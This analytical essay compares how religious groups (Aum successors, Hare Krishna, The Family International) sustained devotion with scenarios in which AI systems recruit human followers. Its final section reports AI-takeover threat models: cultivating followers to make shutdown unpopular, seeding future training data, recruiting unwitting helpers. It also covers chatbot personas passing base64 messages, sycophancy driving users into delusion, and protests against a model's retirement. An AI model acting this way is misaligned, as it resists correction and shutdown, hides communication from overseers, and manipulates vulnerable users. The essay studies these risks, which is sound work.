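By contrast, lay membership has more than doubled since 2000. The 2000 figures came from the group and the 2025 figures from the agency, so different counting methods may explain part of the increase. But the successor groups have recruited steadily, often through yoga classes and social media and without mentioning Aum. They have evidently found it easier to attract lay followers than members willing to live communally.

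Several people returned to the group after prison. Joyu was released in December 1999 and led Aum's reorganization under a new name, Aleph. The group apologized for the attacks, promised to compensate the victims and said it would drop its dangerous teachings. But many members still regarded Asahara as their spiritual leader, and in 2007 Joyu left with about 200 people to found Hikari no Wa (Circle of Light), which rejects Asahara.

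Sixty to seventy renunciates went with Joyu, about a tenth of those in Aleph. By August 2011 only about thirty people were living in the new group's buildings. Baffelli found that for most of those who left the group, joining it had been a first step out of Aum and out of religion altogether. A less demanding group with familiar people may have made leaving possible for members who couldn't have managed it in one step.

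### The successor groups and the agency that watches them

The three remaining groups are Aleph, Hikari no Wa, and an unnamed group that left Aleph in 2015. A 1999 law requires them to let the agency inspect their buildings and to report their members and assets every three months. According to the agency's *Outline of the Eighth Decision to Renew Surveillance* (2024), since 2024 they have also had to report whether each member is a renunciate or a lay member, and each renunciate's rank. A separate commission decides every three years whether to continue the surveillance, and it has always agreed to.

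On November 2, 2026, the agency asked for a ninth renewal, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Agency Requests Renewal of Surveillance of Aum Shinrikyo* (2026). The agency argued that Asahara, eight years after his execution, still has absolute influence over all three groups, that the groups keep a doctrine that recommends killing, and that they are as closed and hierarchical as they were in 1995.

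The agency has an interest in reaching these conclusions. Aoki (2026), a journalist and harsh critic of the agency, recalls in *Japan's Public Security Police 2026* that until fairly recently politicians from several parties called it useless, proposed abolishing it, and cut its staff. Monitoring what remains of Aum gives it a task that most Japanese people support. The commission can act only at the request of the agency's head, and much of the evidence comes from the agency, although the groups can respond.

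Some of that evidence is easy to accept. Inspectors have photographed portraits of Asahara on the altars of Aleph and the unnamed group, along with written vows of devotion to him. The dates when members joined are also on record. The agency treats the large number of long-standing members as a sign of danger, but it could equally mean that the groups consist largely of people in their fifties and sixties who have nowhere else to go.

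The case against Hikari no Wa is weaker. Joyu says that Aum's teachings were completely wrong and that his group is a class for studying philosophy. The agency says he is only hiding Asahara. It has good reason to suspect this, because before founding the group Joyu told followers they could worship something connected with Asahara without using his name or picture. But the agency now treats ordinary Buddhist images as disguised portraits of Asahara, and when the group stopped displaying three of them together, it counted that as more disguise. It is hard to see what Joyu could do that the agency would count in his favor. Baffelli, who interviewed his members for several years, declined to vouch for their sincerity or to endorse the agency's view. All three groups went to court over the renewal in 2021.

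Aleph rarely comments publicly, and Baffelli tried several times to contact it without success. Since March 2023 the commission has repeatedly barred it from using many of its buildings and from accepting donations, because it would not report all its assets. Later that year Aleph stopped letting lay members into its centers. It told them to practice at home, and it broadcast events to them online, sometimes from vehicles. Total membership of the three groups fell only from about 1,650 to 1,600 by January 2025. Lay followers who had lost most of their face-to-face contact with renunciates generally remained members, at least on paper.

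The agency also says that Asahara's second son, who was a baby during the subway attack, has secretly led Aleph as its new guru since about 2014. It says he directs personnel and finances through online meetings and has disobedient leaders stripped of their rank or sent away for "long-term practice." The commission accepted that he and his mother belong to Aleph. Jiji Press' *Ex-Aum Leader's 2nd Son Seeks Damages from Govt* (2026) reported in April that he had sued the government over an attempt to inspect his home, and had told the court that he didn't believe in Aum and had "never been a member of Aleph."

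The offenses the agency lists from recent inspections are minor. Members have hidden laptops under bedding, grabbed an inspector's hand and driven off when inspectors arrived. Refusing an inspection carries a maximum penalty of a year in prison or a fine of 500,000 yen. These acts are therefore some evidence of risk tolerance, but little evidence about willingness to kill.

A more serious plan came from a member of Aum's Russian following, most of which had disappeared within a few years. He had planned to set off bombs in Tokyo to force Asahara's release, and a Russian court tried him in January 2002.

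## Hare Krishna and The Family International after full-time life declined

The Hare Krishna movement and The Family International lost most of their full-time members more quietly than Aum, whose full-time membership collapsed after mass murder and mass arrests. Many former full-timers kept their beliefs but took jobs and private homes, much as Western members of the Unification Church did. The activities they gave up suggest what full-time life had contributed.

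The Hare Krishna movement's formal name is the International Society for Krishna Consciousness, or ISKCON. A. C. Bhaktivedanta Swami Prabhupada, a Hindu holy man from Calcutta, founded it in New York in 1966, a year after arriving in America. Much of what is known about its later history comes from the sociologist E. Burke Rochford, who studied it for thirty years. In *Hare Krishna Transformed* (2007), he says he sat on ISKCON's North American Board of Education in the 1990s, so he took part in some of the debates he describes.

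### Temple life and book sales

In January 1967 Prabhupada moved to the hippie district of San Francisco, where ISKCON gained 150 to 200 converts in two years. Many had just arrived in the city and had nowhere permanent to live, so ISKCON began communal living to keep them. Residents worshipped at 4:30 in the morning and repeated the Hare Krishna mantra 1,728 times a day, counting on beads. They gave up meat, gambling, alcohol, drugs, tea and coffee, and sex except to conceive children.

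Most of ISKCON's money came from *sankirtan*, which covers chanting in public, preaching, and offering books for donations. From the early 1970s members sold Prabhupada's commentaries on Hindu scripture in parking lots and shopping malls, and later in airports. By a conservative estimate, hardback books alone brought in more than $13 million in North America between 1974 and 1978. ISKCON had communities in 36 North American cities in 1975, so the average was about $72,000 a year per community, though some of the money paid for expansion abroad.

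Leaders arranged family life around the selling. Temple presidents chose marriage partners partly to keep good sellers at work, and might refuse to find a husband for a successful saleswoman if she would have to move away. At New Vrindaban, a commune in West Virginia, people used to say of pregnant women, "Dump the load and hit the road." From the age of four or five, children went to boarding schools called *gurukulas*, which freed their parents to sell books.

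### Why the income fell

Hare Krishna book sales in North America grew until 1976, but by 1980 they had fallen to less than a quarter of their peak, probably for several reasons. The number of new initiates had been falling since 1974, which left fewer young people to sell books. Opponents of cults had convinced much of the public that Hare Krishnas were dangerous as well as odd. The sellers were also getting married. One man who married in 1977 told Rochford that couples expected to keep living in the temple but wanted to stop selling books, and that the celibate men eventually began asking why they should support them.

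Hare Krishna leaders tried selling records, paintings, candles and food, with only brief success. They had few other sources of income because they had earlier discouraged members from starting businesses, partly out of concern that a business might compete with book sales. Temples could no longer afford to house families, and leaders pushed many of them to move out and find jobs and homes.

The table draws on two surveys of members, mostly in the United States, that Rochford, in *Family Formation*, compares. Neither was a random sample.

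| Members who | 1980 | 1991–92 |
|---|---|---|
| Had never married | 53% | 15% |
| Had children | 27% | 70% |
| Worked for ISKCON or its businesses | 95% | 31% |
| Were self-employed or worked for outsiders | 2% | 36% |
| Had no paid job | 0% | 25% |

Most of the change came from one generation of converts growing older. Over those twelve years the median age rose by about eleven years, while the median year of joining moved only from 1975 to 1976 or 1977. ISKCON had evidently recruited few new people, so the change was not simply due to newer, less committed recruits. However, the later survey leaves out anyone who quit between the two surveys.

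Prabhupada told senior disciples as early as 1972 that married members should earn money and live outside the temple. Temple presidents ignored him because they would have lost sellers and control. When Rochford began studying the Los Angeles community in 1975, members found it scandalous for a family to move even a few blocks away, and called families that did "fringies." By the early 1990s, two-thirds of members lived in homes that ISKCON did not own.

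Lay members could not easily replace the lost income. The typical household in the 1991–92 survey earned between $6,000 and $15,000 a year. Prabhupada had asked householders, as ISKCON calls its married members, to give half their income, but few gave close to that much. Even at half, a household earning $10,000 would have contributed $5,000, and a community would have needed 14 or 15 such households to match its average book income in the 1970s, or about 35 after adjusting for inflation.

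### The Prabhupada Centennial Survey

In 1993 ISKCON's Governing Body Commission decided to survey the movement ahead of the hundredth anniversary of Prabhupada's birth. Rochford ran the survey, and his summary, *Prabhupada Centennial Survey*, reports 1,996 replies from 53 countries. About 80 percent of the questions came from devotees. Local temples handed out the forms. Some followed the sampling instructions, others gave a form to everybody or only to residents, and some gave out none.

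Rochford's book uses replies collected in 1995 and 1996 from 556 people in the United States and Canada. Of these, 251 were full-time members, 145 were congregational members, 94 had left, and 66 said they had never officially joined. The full-time members were ISKCON's core adherents, though some probably had outside jobs by then.

Full-time members were more committed than congregational members and did more for the movement. This is partly a matter of definition, because Rochford describes congregational members as the less committed and involved ones. Comparing full-time members with and without children is more useful. The two groups believed equally firmly and were about equally observant in chanting, reading Prabhupada's books and keeping the rules. But parents went to far fewer temple services, and those who volunteered gave much less time than volunteers without children. Rochford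 likewise found in *Family Structure, Commitment and Involvement in the Hare Krishna Movement* that the move to family life substantially reduced core members' involvement but had little effect on their commitment. Kanter had expected family ties to compete with commitment to a commune, but here they seem mainly to have reduced the time people gave.

Former members resembled congregational members in belief, private practice and keeping the rules. Seventy-eight percent of former members said their faith came before everything else. Ninety percent ate no meat and 57 percent chanted daily, although only 27 percent held daily worship at home. Fifty-eight percent said they preached to people at work or in daily life, about the same as full-time members and more than congregational members.

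Former and congregational members differed mainly in how far they trusted the leaders. Before Prabhupada died in 1977, he appointed eleven disciples to perform initiations on his behalf. After his death they became gurus in their own right, each ruling a part of the world, and most of them lost their positions over scandals. By 2005 only two of the eleven were still initiating disciples.

| Survey response | Congregational members | Former members |
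|---|---|---|
| Distrust of the GBC was a major limit on their involvement | 19% | 56% |
| Lack of respect for current gurus strongly limited it | 17% | 48% |
| Prabhupada wanted the eleven only to initiate people on his behalf | 49% | 56% |

The former members who replied were probably unusually devout. The questionnaires went out through temples and their contacts, so someone who had lost the faith and moved away was unlikely to get one. If the survey missed two former members for every one who replied, and only 20 percent of those it missed still put their faith first, the figure for all former members would be 39 percent instead of 78 percent.

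In the worldwide results, confidence in the GBC strongly predicted full-time members' commitment to ISKCON, while their opinion of the gurus made no significant difference. Among initiated congregational members, respect for the gurus mattered most. Perhaps full-time members judged the movement by the managers they lived under, while those who came on Sundays relied more on their view of their guru. The correlations could also arise because members who are losing interest become quicker to find fault with the leaders.

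### Householders who stopped obeying

A former temple president told Rochford that he had moved his wife and two small children into an apartment that had no water about 80 percent of the time. Nobody else wanted to live there, and he thought leaders were expected to make such sacrifices. His wife finally told him to either resign and get a job or lose his family.

Householders with their own income could refuse this kind of demand, as they did at New Raman-reti, a community near Alachua, Florida. It had about fifteen residents in the mid-1980s. Then some of ISKCON's most experienced teachers settled there, and families followed in search of a school. By 2006 it had about 300 households and was the largest ISKCON community in North America. In 1991 residents set up a fund and began donating to it instead of directly to the temple, and the next year they started electing a community board.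 The board voted no confidence in the GBC in 2000 and declared in April 2001 that it did not accept the GBC's authority at all.

Many of these householders had been Prabhupada's own disciples and still believed in him. It is hard to tell whether independent living or the scandals had made them less obedient. *The Fading of Utopia*, an essay on ISKCON's decline, gives a perceived failure of leadership as the main cause and also mentions a growing bureaucracy. But temple residents heard about the same scandals and could lose their homes if they defied the leadership, while a householder could simply stop donating.

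ISKCON shrank less than its loss of residents would suggest. It had 50 communities in the United States in 1983 and 44 in 2006, when Rochford estimated its North American membership at about 50,000. But as longtime members left, temples had begun to court Indian immigrants, many of whom were already Hindus. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *ISKCON Timeline*, the movement later appealed mainly to South Asians. The 50,000 figure is therefore weak evidence of how many original converts stayed.

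### Grades of membership in The Family

The Family International began in the late 1960s as the Children of God, a radical group of young Christians from the counterculture. Its founder, David Berg, taught that the Second Coming was near and that members should devote their lives to saving souls. They lived in communal homes in up to ninety countries. After Berg died in 1994, Karen Zerby and Steven Kelly, known as Maria and Peter, led the group and introduced a charter of members' rights and duties.

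The charter and later rules sorted members by how much they were willing to do. According to *Children of God / The Family International* in CDAMM, a dictionary of apocalyptic movements, Zerby suggested in 2000 that members who were not fully committed should leave. In 2004 the leaders added a grade for missionaries who wanted to live outside the communities. Wikipedia's *The Family International* describes separate rules for each lower grade and regular inspections for the highest.

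| Membership grade | What members owed |
|---|---|
| Family Disciples, earlier called Charter Members | Communal living, full-time mission work and strict rules, with a review of each home every six months |
| Missionary Members, from 2004 | Mission work under their own rules, without living in a community |
| Fellow Members | A looser commitment, also under their own rules |
| All members after 2010 | A monthly report, a contribution, acceptance of the statement of faith, and some evangelism |

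The Family's lower grades let people step down without leaving, whereas ISKCON's "fringies" lost their reputation when they stepped down. But The Family's leaders were also trying to make the highest grade stricter, which Iannaccone's model would predict leads to a smaller and more active core. In the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *The Family International Timeline (2009-Present)*, the sociologists Gordon and Gary Shepherd judge that the campaigns of the early 2000s did not halt the drift toward a freer life for long.

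### The Reboot

Zerby and Kelly announced a complete reorganization, which they called the Reboot, at a conference in Salt Lake City in 2009 and carried it out the following year. Members could now live where they liked, take ordinary jobs and send their children to school. The leaders cut the charter from 310 pages to about thirty and withdrew the group's earlier publications for review. They also suggested that the Second Coming might be another thirty years or more away. They told members, "We don't know what the future holds," in a statement reproduced in World-Wide Religious News' *The Family International*.

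Most of the communal homes soon closed, although nobody was required to leave them. Most residents may have been waiting for permission to go, or enough may have left that the others could not keep the homes running. If four of twelve adults moved out, for example, the other eight might be unable to pay the rent or teach the children, and might have to leave too.

The table combines figures from Shepherd and Shepherd with Claire Borowik's figures in the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *The Family International Timeline (2010-Present)*, some of which come from the group's internal reports.

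| Date | Members | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | About 6,000 core members | Shepherd and Shepherd |
| 2010 | 5,400 adults | Borowik |
| Late 2012 | About 3,600 | Shepherd and Shepherd |
| December 2021 | 1,410 | Borowik |

Membership fell by 74 percent between 2010 and 2021. Borowik reports that it fell by 32 percent in the first two years, or about 18 percent a year. After that it fell by an average of roughly 10 percent a year.

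These figures count people who file a report and send money. Someone who stopped filing might still believe, and some former members went on giving money directly to missionaries they knew. But filing a report takes little effort, and in 2012 only about 500 members, or 14 percent, had posted accounts of their mission work on the group's website. Missionary work must therefore have fallen much further than membership.

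Barker, who had tracked the Unification Church's workshop guests, also studied The Family and called its overall change a "radical deradicalization." Borowik cites her finding that most members took jobs, studied for new careers or joined mainstream Christian ministries, although many continued some missionary work.

The Family's leaders had promised a lighter replacement organization, but in 2013 Kelly announced that they wouldn't create one. The members' website offered no online services, prayer groups or chat rooms. Borowik's *From Radical Jesus People to Virtual Religion* describes what remained as a virtual community with little formal structure. An ISKCON householder could still go to the temple for the Sunday feast, but members of The Family had worshipped in the communal homes and had no other building. The Family's losses therefore reflect the end of almost all organized contact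 as well as the end of full-time life, and the leaders had changed the doctrine at the same time.

### What caused the decline

Commitment in The Family was weakening before 2010. Shepherd and Shepherd describe older members who were tired of repeated campaigns and worried about health care. They had expected the world to end before health care became a concern, but the expected end kept moving further away. Well over half of the second generation were leaving in their teens or early twenties. Potential converts could read about the group's past online.

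The second generation also had influence at the group's headquarters, where young adults made up a majority of the staff. In Christianity Today's *Sex Cult Cleans House* (2012), one of the Shepherds suspects that these young adults helped shape the Reboot. James Chancellor, who wrote a book on the group, thought Zerby and Kelly might have concluded for themselves that the movement had deep errors. Critics suggested the pair were retiring with the group's money. An earlier study by John Bozeman, summarized in Religion Watch, found that the second generation was apparently taking over leadership while the group kept its distinctive identity. So not all the young people who stayed were trying to leave, and some may have wanted to change the group enough that they could remain in it.

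If that was their aim, they largely failed. By the end of 2021, about two-thirds of the members belonged to the first generation, and most of these were in their sixties or seventies. Many younger members had said in online surveys that the group was no longer relevant to them without communal living and home education. They had complained about the restrictions of communal life, but it had also given them reasons to belong.

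The membership figures give some support to the idea that full-time life had sustained commitment. If the Reboot had only released people who already wanted to leave, losses should have been heavy at first and then small. They slowed but continued at about 10 percent a year for nine years, and deaths can explain only part of that. The rest suggests that commitment kept weakening without communal life. However, nobody knows how fast members would have left if the homes had stayed open, and the leaders ended communal life partly because it was already in trouble.

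ISKCON offers a somewhat better test, because lack of money forced many householders out of full-time life whether or not they wanted to leave. Its second generation can't have started the change, because in 1980, after book income had collapsed, only about a quarter of members had children, and most of those children were young.

A general loss of faith does not explain it well either. In the *Prabhupada Centennial Survey*, 80 percent of those with outside jobs said they would work within the movement if it could pay enough to support them. They may have wanted the work more than the supervision, since most members in the 1991–92 survey preferred to run their households independently of ISKCON. Full-time life in ISKCON seems to have sustained members' labor, attendance and obedience more than their private belief. But the surveys were least likely to reach people who lost their faith after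 moving out, and the guru scandals happened during the same years.

### Abuse and lawbreaking

Full-time life in ISKCON made child abuse more likely in its boarding schools. Parents were away selling books, and leaders discouraged them from getting involved in the schools. Because selling had more prestige than teaching, temples often sent the schools people who had failed at selling. One headmaster told Rochford that a guru took away the only teacher for sixteen older boys and told the headmaster to find somebody else.

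In 1998 ISKCON's youth ministry surveyed 115 former students. Twenty-five percent said they had suffered sexual abuse for more than a year, and another 29 percent for between one month and one year. Thirty-one percent said a teacher or someone older had repeatedly hit them hard enough to leave marks. The sample was not random, so these rates may not hold for all students, and a longtime teacher said the abuse did not happen in every school. But by January 2002, ISKCON's child protection office had received allegations against more than 300 people. The North American boarding schools had all closed by 1986, largely because the money ran out and parents no longer needed them to look after their children while they sold books. A few reopened later, but most children now lived with their parents and went to day schools.

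In The Family, the abuse had more to do with what the founder taught. Berg encouraged women to have sex with potential converts, and held that sexual acts outside marriage were permissible if they were loving and harmed no one. Adults sexually abused children in some communal homes from the late 1970s through most of the 1980s. Shepherd and Shepherd credit Zerby and Kelly with reforms that stopped it. If they are right, full-time communal living continued for about twenty years without abuse on that scale, so it can't have been the only cause of the abuse. But their account relies partly on the group's spokespeople, and some former members accuse Zerby and Kelly of complicity. According to EBSCO's *The Family International (new religious movement)*, people who grew up in the group have described sexual and psychological abuse by Berg and other leaders.

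Bhaktipada's power over the New Vrindaban commune is a likelier explanation for the worst crimes connected with ISKCON than full-time living alone, since members elsewhere followed much the same daily routine. Like the other gurus who succeeded Prabhupada, he had almost complete control of his own territory. Two former residents of New Vrindaban were murdered, and prosecutors pursued Bhaktipada. A court convicted him of racketeering and mail fraud in 1991, but an appeals court overturned the verdict. In 1996 he pleaded guilty to one count of racketeering, though he accepted no responsibility for the murders.

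Temple communities could gather a crowd quickly. In April 2001, about a hundred devotees from ISKCON's temple at Mayapur, India, tried to evict a dissident group from a temple in Calcutta. According to the dissidents' account, which Rochford cites, the devotees assaulted fifteen people and police arrested 72 of the attackers. That same month, householders in Florida broke with ISKCON's Governing Body Commission by passing a board resolution.

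## Chatbot devotees and scenarios of AI-recruited operatives

The groups described so far had human leaders, who could house recruits, pay them and watch them work. The kind of AI that safety writers worry about would have to recruit helpers through a screen. In one of their scenarios, a few helpers are fanatical and many are lukewarm.

### The scenario in its proponents' terms

*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in 2025, imagines an AI with a deep understanding of history and psychology that can run only in one large datacenter. If it tried to build a drone factory or a biology laboratory, people would notice and could shut it down. It therefore sets out to make shutdown unpopular:

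1. A minority of the public takes up its ideas as something like a religion.
2. Opponents could easily discredit a movement made up only of fanatics. So the AI also appeals to people who see the religion as a metaphor for prosperity, and to powerful people who expect the AI to win and want to be on its side.
3. Politicians and companies start to court this following, which makes the AI costly to attack.
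4. Public ideas about what an AI may do change, and the limits on it loosen.

Nobody in this story has to commit a crime. The fanatics supply energy, and the lukewarm majority makes the movement respectable.

The author is very uncertain about all this. The scenario needs a long period in which AI can sway whole populations but can't rapidly improve itself or seize infrastructure. It also assumes that one AI is well ahead of the rest. A commenter pointed out that the AI would not need goals of its own, because a company could tell it to win over the public.

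The essay's weakest claim is that 25 to 30 percent of the public readily adopts new fanatical beliefs. Its only support for this is a general appeal to history. At the Unification Church's London workshops, only about one in ten guests joined full-time, and those guests were already interested. Adopting a belief is easier than joining full-time, but the gap between the two figures is still large.

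Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, considers a more modest plan, in which an AI that knows it can't take over might prepare the way for a successor. It would gather followers with time to spare, hide its intentions in mystical language, get its ideas into later models' training text, and look for political ways to stop companies from retiring particular models. Lopez thinks this is possible but not the most likely explanation for the behavior she found among chatbot users.

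*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes an AI agent that plans a crime and hires people with the right skills to help. These helpers don't have to believe in anything, and each may know only part of the plan. The idea for the crime could come from the agent's user, a misaligned AI, or an outsider who has slipped instructions into the material the agent reads.

### Which kinds of help need devotion

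Human helpers could provide an AI with access, a legal identity, physical labor or political cover. The AI might get much of this help just by paying or deceiving people.

| Kind of help | Could pay or deception be enough? | When devotion would matter |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a place or organization | Sometimes, if the request seems routine | The helper must knowingly betray an employer |
| A legal identity, for contracts or property | Often | The helper must keep up the role for years, or under questioning |
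| Physical work | Often, if the job seems harmless | The purpose is obvious and most people would refuse |
| Political cover | Only partly, since exposure discredits paid supporters | A few organizers must work hard for nothing; most supporters can be lukewarm |

Devotion matters most when helpers can see what a task is for and would otherwise refuse. A hired worker who becomes suspicious can quit or call the police and lose only a fee. Berman's defection constraint is weaker when workers suspect nothing, because they have little to betray. Aum Shinrikyo seems to have relied on both devoted and unwitting helpers. Renunciates released the sarin, while some of the people who worked on the weapons program may not have known what it was for.

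Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* goes further and argues that AI labor could replace human followers. Even dictators have needed soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. A workforce of AI systems loyal to one person would remove that check, and the new ruler could then replace even the people who supported the coup. Forethought is mainly worried about heads of state, military officials and company leaders who use AI to seize power. But the same reasoning applies to an AI acting for itself, which would not need to persuade people to do jobs that robots could do.

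The two arguments mostly concern different periods. Forethought assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as weapons development and hacking, and part of its case depends on armies having already deployed robots and drones. Human helpers would matter most before then. If that earlier period is short, an AI may not have time to train many operatives, at least at the pace of the older groups. Jane Stork attempted a murder about eight years after she first telephoned a Rajneesh center. But even in Forethought's scenario, a large lukewarm following could help an AI by supporting the decision to deploy the robots.

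### Spiral personas

The closest thing to such a following so far appeared in the spring of 2025, when users of ChatGPT, mostly of its GPT-4o model, began to report that their chatbot had "awakened." The chatbot often had its own name and wrote at length about consciousness, recursion and a symbol called the Spiral. Lopez, a software engineer, called these characters "spiral personas" and their loose, quasi-religious ideology "Spiralism."

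Lopez had set out to learn what chatbots were doing with users who had become psychotic. She read through hundreds and perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts, along with a few other sites, by hand in case an AI assistant distorted the results. In a typical account, posts about the AI replaced the user's earlier interests, and the chatbot had evidently written many of these posts. Most of these users did not seem psychotic. She thought the people most at risk were those who used psychedelics or a lot of cannabis, had a mental illness, neurodivergence or a brain injury, or were interested in mysticism. These were impressions, and she had no comparison group.

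By the time she answered readers' questions, she had recorded 115 cases. She guessed that the total was between 2,000 and the low tens of thousands, and elsewhere put the upper end at 10,000, which is 87 times the number she had recorded. ChatGPT had around 800 million users, so 10,000 cases would be one in 80,000.

The estimate can't include people who never posted. One commenter noted that most people rarely or never post online, and that if the same was true of these users, more than a million people could be affected. The lower figure is right only if the personas turn people who rarely post into frequent posters. Lopez's impression that perhaps 30 percent of the accounts were new gives that idea some support, although their owners may have had older accounts.

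#### What users did for the personas

Users posted long statements in the persona's name and answered one another with text copied from their chatbots, so two chatbots could converse through them. One user joked that they were "being used as copy and paste bots." Users also shared prompts that could bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot, and saved descriptions of their own chatbot's persona so it could continue on another company's model. Some started forums or websites, wrote manifestos intended partly for the training data of future models, or campaigned for AI rights.

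CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, a March 2026 update by Lopez, reports that about 30 percent of cases led to an organized project of this kind. If that share applies to the 115 recorded cases, it would be about 35 people. The share among all users with such a persona is probably lower, because people who start projects are easier to find.

Some users may have passed on messages without knowing their contents, which would make them closer to couriers than to operatives. In one exchange, two personas switched to base64, a common text encoding that people can't read at a glance. Lopez decoded the messages and found rules against lethal force, a posting schedule, and named roles for new helpers, but she doesn't report that anyone filled those roles.

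#### Parasites, believers or a cult

Lopez called the personas "parasitic" when they harmed their users, mainly by encouraging false beliefs. One commenter objected that this leaves out the users' reasons, since someone who thinks a sentient being is trapped and asking for help will naturally pass on its messages, much as Christians spread the Bible because they believe it is true. Lopez agreed that many users acted out of altruism or curiosity, but thought the chatbots had also inflated their sense of their own importance. Others replied that such people had probably already felt important or unfairly overlooked.

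The problem of separating selection from treatment arises here too. Reddit posts can't settle whether chatbots gave devotees their beliefs or attracted people who already held them, because the posts rarely show what a person believed before the first conversation.

The Week's *Spiralism is the new cult AI users are falling into* quotes a Rolling Stone report that many believers work together on Reddit and Discord to spread the message. Gizmodo's *The Cult of the Chatbot Is Rising* reports that Lopez told Rolling Stone she rejected the word "cult" because the AI systems weren't coordinating and people were organizing themselves around them. Her later experiments fit this view. TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026) reports that she brought out similar behavior in a small Google model whose training data ended in August 2024, before Spiralism took off. Models can therefore produce these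 themes without having learned them from Spiralists.

Spiralists cannot be deployed as a group of agents either, because each has a separate persona and no leader can give orders to all of them.

### Research on delusion and emotional support

Many more people confide in chatbots than treat them as spiritual beings. In *The Guru in Your Pocket*, Shipley (2026), who studies new religious movements, cites a Pew survey in which about one in ten American adults, and one in five of those under 30, said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice. Shipley asks whether this could be the beginning of a new religious movement. The survey shows a large potential audience for one, but asking a chatbot for advice about a breakup is very different from being devoted to it.

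OpenAI estimates that 0.07 percent of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of mania or psychosis (reported by Michigan Public, 2026). With 800 million weekly users, that would be 560,000 people. Some of them would have been ill anyway, so the figure does not measure how often chatbots cause delusions. It also leaves out people who are devoted to a chatbot persona but otherwise well.

In *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said that intensive chatbot use had detached them from reality. Many had started with practical tasks and moved on to emotional support, role-play or joint work on a grand theory, while the chatbot praised their ideas. Some came to think the chatbot was alive. They publicized their work, contacted outsiders or tried to get patents, and some lost sleep or money or damaged their relationships. The study can't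 show how common these experiences are, because it had only nine participants, all volunteers. It also leaves out people who still believe, since all nine had come to see their experience as a delusion.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) uses the conversations themselves, so it doesn't rely on users' memories. One user came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future and decided to notify space agencies. Another regarded the chatbot as omniscient and sacred. One user, who had expressed love for the chatbot and believed they were being watched, died by suicide while messaging with it.

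Even users who aren't unusually gullible can fall into these spirals, according to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026). It models a user who weighs evidence perfectly but talks to a chatbot that tends to agree. The user treats each reply as new evidence, becomes more confident, and states the idea more strongly the next time. Limiting the chatbot to true information doesn't prevent this, because it can still choose facts that favor the user's idea. Warning users about flattery helps but doesn't remove the problem. The model shows that flattery could be enough to cause a spiral, but it doesn't show how many real cases flattery explains.

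*DelusionEval* (2026) tested current models using transcripts from 18 users who had reported delusional spirals, and found that the models still behaved in ways typical of such spirals. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that researchers usually test models through programming interfaces, while most people use an app, so test results may not match what users see. A psychiatric review from June 2026, summarized by TechRepublic, suggests that chatbots amplify a belief by copying the user's language, personalizing their replies and failing to challenge the user. The review presents this as a hypothesis that still needs clinical testing.

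### How devotees compare with members of the older groups

| | Full-time members of the older groups | Chatbot devotees |
|---|---|---|
| Housing | Usually shared | Their own |
| Peers | Other believers, often all day | Online forums, where chatbots write many of the posts |
| Supervision | Leaders and other members, with gaps | The chatbot has only what users tell it or what it can find online |
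| Exit costs | Often home, income, friends and marriage | The persona, online friends and a sense of mission |
| Orders | Jobs, moves, sometimes marriages and crimes | Mostly requests to post, copy or save text |
| Risks taken | Careers, savings, health, sometimes prison | Sleep, money, relationships and sometimes mental health |

None of this research describes people who work full-time for a persona and live on its support. The closest cases are people who gave a persona most of their energy for a while. A commenter on Lopez's essay described having boundless energy, eating and sleeping little, and feeling invincible from April to about late June 2025. Other readers recognized this as mania. The commenter wrote blog posts about an impossible theory of physics during the episode but apparently kept working.

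Money is one obstacle to having full-time members. The Unification Church's fundraisers brought in far more than it cost to feed them, while a spiral persona brings in no money for itself, and its user may be paying a subscription to the company that runs it. An AI with money could pay people to work for it full-time, but it would then be hard to tell believers from employees.

The online forums provide some of the company that a commune would. CivAI quotes a user who was bullied on a general ChatGPT forum and now talks almost only to AI. Mockery from outsiders may therefore strengthen the attachment, as hostility from relatives sometimes did in the older groups. But a forum member can log off and have dinner with a skeptical spouse. Some members have also changed their minds. One posted an apology for everything they had written, and another gave up a belief they had held for six months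 when a different chatbot challenged it.

A persona can check whether a post has appeared online, but it can't easily check anything done offline. Alma Peralta lied to Sheela about carrying out a poisoning in The Dalles, and a chatbot's user could do the same with even less risk of discovery. The company running the chatbot can supervise more easily because the conversations pass through its servers. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), OpenAI's head of ChatGPT confirmed in September 2025 that the service could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation.

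Some people have followed a chatbot's directions offline. OPB's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026) describes a woman named Small, who had been writing screenplays with ChatGPT when it told her that it had been with her through many lifetimes. She thought this was crazy at first, but the chatbot kept insisting, and she eventually went where it told her to go. Her initial doubt makes this better evidence of influence than a post by someone who was already enthusiastic. However, she wanted to find a soulmate and the trip harmed nobody, so the case is weak evidence of whether she would have obeyed an order she found wrong.

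The same limit applies to most of the known behavior. Users lost money and sleep, but many did not expect these losses, and few of the requests would have tested their conscience.

### When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users on August 7, 2025, when it introduced GPT-5. Thousands of people protested within hours, and the company restored the old model within days. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analyzed 1,482 posts from only 381 accounts during the first nine days of the protest. About 27 percent of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13 percent described relying on it for work or other tasks. One student said the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend." Others were angry mainly because they had paid for a choice of models and lost it.

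The protest is the best example so far of followers providing political cover for an AI. It partly fits the scenario in *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, since a passionate minority and many ordinary customers wanted the same thing. CivAI reports that an OpenAI employee noticed that many of the messages asking for GPT-4o's return were clearly written by GPT-4o. Lopez is no longer sure that the model had such defenders merely by luck.

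But people who use a chatbot for most of their writing would also use it to write a complaint. OpenAI had built a friendly product and its customers liked it, which easily explains the protest without any plan by the model. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who considers the attachment itself a safety concern, since it can lead users to oppose a model's retirement. Whether or not a popular model had any goals, its users might fight to keep it even if the company discovered a serious fault.

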